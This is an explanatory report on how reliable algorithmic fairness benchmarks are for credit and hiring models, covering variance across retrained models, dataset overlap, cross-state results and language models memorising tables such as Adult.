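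Training a single model doesn't show whether a gap between groups would persist if the model were retrained. If ten versions of a credit model, trained on the same data with the same method, have gaps ranging from 6 points in favour of men to 4 points in favour of women, one research team could report bias against women and another bias against men. Training several versions and publishing the spread would show that neither result is reliable.

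The average gap over the ten versions might be close to zero, but a bank would use only one version. If it picked the one with the 6-point gap, its female applicants would face that gap on every application. The average would not help them, just as the balanced total did not help the Black applicants for the analyst job.

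## Whether results on one dataset hold on another

Suppose a method for reducing bias halves the gap between men and women on the Adult dataset. That result alone doesn't show whether the method works in general or depends on something particular to Adult.

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, tested seven such methods on FairGround, their collection of 44 tables. They paired each table with its sensitive attributes, singly or in combination, which gave 136 test cases. On each case they trained the seven methods and an ordinary logistic regression five times, with different random splits of the data, or 5,440 models in total.

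No method ranked best in every combination. LFR and adversarial debiasing, which trains a predictor against a second model whose task is to predict the sensitive attribute, both tended to rank well. But their ranks varied considerably between combinations, and LFR sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

Many results differed from those of the ordinary model by no more than 0.01, on measures that run from 0 to 1. Rankings based on differences this small can easily change. In a German Credit test set with 90 borrowers coded as women, changing the decision for one borrower moves the group's approval rate by 1.1 percentage points, which can reverse the order of two methods half a point apart.

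FairGround's 44 tables are also less varied than they appear, because FairGround counts each published version of a table separately. Four of the tables are versions of the same data on 1,000 German loans, and ten come from the American Community Survey. Grouping the tables by source leaves about 22. Only six tables concern lending. Two concern employment decisions, one with the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters and one with invented applicants.

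Testing on a wider collection of datasets changes which methods look promising. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit alone, three of the seven methods never ranked first on either fairness measure, although each did so on at least one dataset in the full collection. Part of this difference is expected simply from using more datasets. If the winner on each dataset were random, a given method would have a 63% chance of never winning on three datasets, but only a 0.1% chance on 44.

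### Proxies and the choice of columns

Simson and colleagues also looked for dataset characteristics that predict how a method will perform. One of these, which they call Sensitive AUC, measures proxy strength. To calculate it, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the sensitive attribute from the other columns. They then computed the model's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

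For the bank in the tenure example, tenure alone gives a score of 0.70. Two more columns of the same strength would raise it to 0.84.

For each method, the researchers then trained another random forest to predict the method's effect on fairness from such characteristics. Sensitive AUC was influential for every method. Differences in base rates mattered greatly for some methods and hardly at all for others. (The paper calls its outcome the equalized odds difference, but the formula it gives is the equal opportunity difference.)

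An importance score shows that a characteristic, such as proxy strength, helps to predict a method's effect, but not whether strong proxies make the method work better or worse, or whether they cause the difference.

Even so, the finding matters to anyone who chooses attributes. Removing Adult's relationship column makes sex harder to predict, so two teams that report results on Adult, one with that column and one without, may be testing their methods on different problems. A race column filled in at random would have a Sensitive AUC of about 0.5, so it could not be used to test how a method handles proxies. Researchers could report Sensitive AUC beside each result and repeat the test without the strongest proxies.

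### Comparing methods on equal terms

Some of the instability may come from how researchers compare methods. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) describes two common errors. Researchers compare methods that start from different underlying models, or methods that remove different amounts of the gap. A method can then look better because its underlying model was more accurate or because it left more of the gap in place.

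Their procedure corrects for both:

1. Take each trained model, including those that a fairness method produced, and choose the cut-offs for each group that maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. They call this step unprocessing.
2. Pick the model that is now the most accurate.
3. Adjust that model's cut-offs to reach each possible level of equality in error rates, and compare it with the original models at the same level.

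Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on the five *folktables* tasks and a survey of medical spending. On every dataset, adjusting the cut-offs of the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tested.

This result and FairGround's can both be right. Simson and colleagues applied cut-off adjustment to logistic regression, while Cruz and Hardt first searched for the most accurate model available. The theory behind Cruz and Hardt's result requires scores close to the best possible, and a table of 1,000 loans may be too small to produce them. All of their data came from two US surveys. A US lender could not lawfully use their best-performing method, cut-off adjustment, for race, because it sets a different cut-off for each group.

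The two studies' results also differ on LFR. Cruz and Hardt found that it could equalise error rates only with a large loss of accuracy, which a ranking by fairness alone would not show.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tests one fairness method, applied after training, in eight evaluations, including some on loans from the Lending Club platform and on US government-backed farm loans. As the title indicates, the method helped in some cases and did harm in others.

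### Tables with little bias to remove

A bias-reduction method cannot show much on a dataset where an ordinary model already treats the groups alike. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary models ten times on each dataset, with different random splits, for *FFB*, a benchmark of bias-reduction methods that act during training. The table gives some of the demographic parity differences, in percentage points.

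| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Average gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 16.7 | 0.7 |
| German Credit | Sex | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| German Credit | Age | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| ACSIncome | Sex | 9.1 | 0.3 |
| ACSEmployment | Sex | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| ACSMobility | Race | 0.1 | 0.2 |

On German Credit, a method could appear to remove four points of the sex gap when only the data split had changed. Another problem with the German Credit row is that Han and colleagues report 2.23 men for each woman, which matches the count from the faulty 1994 documentation.

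Whether a dataset counts as biased also depends on the measure. ACSEmployment had almost no demographic parity difference between the sexes, but an equalized odds gap of 10.8 points.

### Across US states and years

Ding and colleagues kept the task and columns the same and varied only the state. They trained a separate income model for each state and applied the three methods described earlier. LFR reduced the racial gap in predicted high incomes by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Adjusting the cut-offs lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others.

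When models trained in one state were tested in the other 49, accuracy and the racial gap could each rise or fall, and a model adjusted to give equal rates in its training state could give unequal rates elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that equal rates in the training state require approving members of group A with high scores and members of group B with high or medium scores. The same rule can give unequal rates in a state where the groups' scores are distributed differently.

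| State | Group A, high score | Group B, high score | Group B, medium score | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 40% | 35% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Third | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20% |

The rule is the same in all three states, but it favours group B by 20 points in the second and group A by 20 points in the third, because the groups' scores are distributed differently in those states.

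Ding and colleagues found that results varied less over time than across states, though they leave open why. They trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on data from each year through 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the racial gap stayed almost constant, with or without bias reduction. The test covered only four years, so it offers little support for applying conclusions from Adult's 1994 data today.

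A company that operates nationally must therefore decide whether to apply a correction nationally or state by state. When Ding and colleagues trained a model for each state, corrected it with LFR and combined the results, the racial gap was 14.0 points and accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 16.6 points and 78.7% for a single national model. Adjusting the cut-offs brought the national gap close to zero with either approach, but accuracy was 80.2% when they were adjusted state by state and 79.2% when they were adjusted nationally.

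### A comparison with European data

Evidence from outside the United States is scarce. Simson and colleagues report that nearly 60% of their datasets come from the United States. Their breakdown by country adds up to 47 datasets, but the collection lists 44 tables, of which 25 (57%) are from the United States. Most of the others come from Portugal and Germany, and none is specifically from an African country.

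Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, searched a catalogue of more than 200 fairness datasets for a European replacement for the three usual ones. They wanted open tabular data, no more than 25 years old, with an outcome that is clearly good or bad for the person. Only Student Performance met all the criteria. It covers pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools, and the version they used has 649 rows.

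They applied the same bias-reduction method to Adult, COMPAS and Student Performance, and gradually increased the pressure for equal rates.

On Adult, the gaps between the sexes were small and shrank slightly. On COMPAS, they grew at first and narrowed only at strong settings, where accuracy dropped sharply. The student data had almost no sex gap in predicted passes, so the method had little to reduce. Pupils aged 18 or over did worse than younger ones, but even the mildest setting removed most of that gap.

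A researcher could therefore have judged the same method helpful, harmful or useless, depending on the dataset. It is also unclear whether the age result should count as bias, because older pupils have usually repeated a year, and a school might reasonably use past failures to predict future ones.

Two studies disagree even on how biased models trained on Adult are before any correction. Legast and colleagues found them close to fair, whereas Han and colleagues measured a sex gap of 16.7 points. The difference may arise because the uncorrected model in Legast's study rarely predicted a high income for anyone, which would leave little room for a gap.

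The study covers one method and one small European education dataset, so it cannot show whether findings about US credit or hiring hold in Europe. Its clearest result is that little public data exists to answer that question.

### Tables that language models have already seen

Unlike older classifiers, a language model may do well on Adult partly because it has memorized the dataset. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where copies of Adult have circulated for decades.

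In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) devised four early tests of whether a language model has memorized a dataset. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to continue a file from its first rows, supply the row after a random passage, fill in a distinctive missing value, and give the start of the next row. Both models could reproduce the opening rows of Adult, but the tests found no sign that they had memorized random rows, or any of ACSIncome built from 2022 data.

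The researchers then disguised the tables in stages to see whether accuracy fell. These are GPT-4's results, with the Titanic passenger list for comparison.

| Version of the table | Titanic | Adult | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 81% | 78% |
| Digits slightly changed | 82% | 81% | 78% |
| Columns and categories reworded | 80% | 79% | 77% |
| Names removed and values rescaled | 65% | 63% | 57% |

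Disguising the tables the models had memorised lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points. Changing a few digits removed most of GPT-4's advantage on Titanic but hardly affected its results on Adult. The steep drop in the last row also occurs on the unfamiliar table, so it is probably due to the loss of meaningful names.

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, argue that tests of exact recall miss subtler knowledge. They gave models five-option multiple-choice questions, such as which values belong in the blank cells of a real row. All six models in their final comparison beat random guessing on Adult, and five did so on the Taiwanese credit card data. Older tests of exact recall had found no sign that the models tested had memorized Adult. Larger models generally showed stronger signs of familiarity, so this year's leading models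 may show even stronger ones.

However, a model can beat random guesses without having seen Adult, for example by filling in a missing sex from the word "husband". Silvestri and colleagues compare the results with altered tables and with guesses based on column statistics, but their basic criterion for contamination is only a score better than chance. They also did not measure how much familiarity raises a model's accuracy on the real task.

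Removing copies of test sets from a model's training data is difficult. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, found some complete test sets in the training data of Tabula-8B, a language model specialised in tables. They point out that a search for identical rows will miss copies of the same records with different column names. German Credit circulates in several versions that differ in this way.

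Memorising test data can make a model appear less biased as well as more accurate. Suppose a model approves 70% of the men who would repay and 50% of the women who would repay, an equal opportunity difference of 20 points. If it has memorised the recorded outcomes for 40% of the people in each group and judges the rest as before, it approves 82% of those men and 70% of those women. The measured gap falls to 12 points, although the model would treat new applicants as before. A counterfactual test can also miss bias if the model recognises a row and repeats its recorded label whatever the stated sex.

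Published code can also affect tests that supply only column names. Bordt and colleagues note that the opening rows of these tables often appear in published programming notebooks. A language model given Adult's column names may reproduce those notebooks' choice of columns, and might choose differently for a company's own table. Repeating the request with reworded names and with an unfamiliar table would show how much this affects the results.

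Some conclusions drawn from old datasets hold even if a language model has memorized the data. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* found that language models did clearly worse than traditional classifiers in many settings on three widely studied datasets. If memorization helped the language models there, their real disadvantage was larger than the one measured.

### Keeping or replacing the old benchmarks

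The best argument for keeping the old datasets is that they make studies easier to compare. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), for example, reuses the same 44 tasks as an earlier study, built from five common datasets and four kinds of model, so readers can more confidently attribute differences between the two studies to their methods. The old datasets' faults are also well documented, though it took 25 years for someone to correct German Credit's codes, and a new dataset may have errors that nobody has found yet.

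Papers that name the same dataset can use different files or prepare the data differently. Han and colleagues found that reported accuracy differed between papers by as much as 17 percentage points on Adult and 9 on German Credit. Differences in data preparation and splits can cause such gaps. Simson and colleagues found that "Bank", another popular benchmark, refers to four different files. Their software addresses this by giving every user the same default columns, categories and splits, though users can still change them.

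Legast and colleagues describe an emerging consensus against using Adult, COMPAS and German Credit as benchmarks without a specific justification. Reproducing an earlier result is a good reason to use them, but claiming that a new method will make lending fairer is a poor one, especially when the claim concerns sex and relies on German Credit, in which women can't be identified. Silvestri and colleagues similarly accept the continued use of contaminated tables if researchers disclose the problem and soften their claims.

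The possible replacements answer different questions.

| Source | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Old benchmark tables | Repeating earlier experiments | Known errors, and language models may remember them |
| New census surveys | Testing whether a result varies by place or year | No lending or hiring decisions |
| Simulated applicants | Checking whether a method removes a known bias | The researcher chose the bias |
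| Real decision records | Finding out how applicants fared | Restricted access and missing attributes |

New surveys are the easiest improvement. They are large and well documented, and each year adds rows that existing language models were not trained on. But a method that equalises predicted incomes across 50 states has still not been tested on loan applications. Simulations can include applications, but only with the kinds of bias their designers thought to include.

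Claims about actual lenders and employers require those organizations' own records. A study of four million job applications found gaps at individual positions that census tables could not have shown. Outsiders usually cannot check such work because companies rarely share the data. A lender could reduce that problem by running a published test program on its own records and releasing the results by group, which would at least let others inspect the method.
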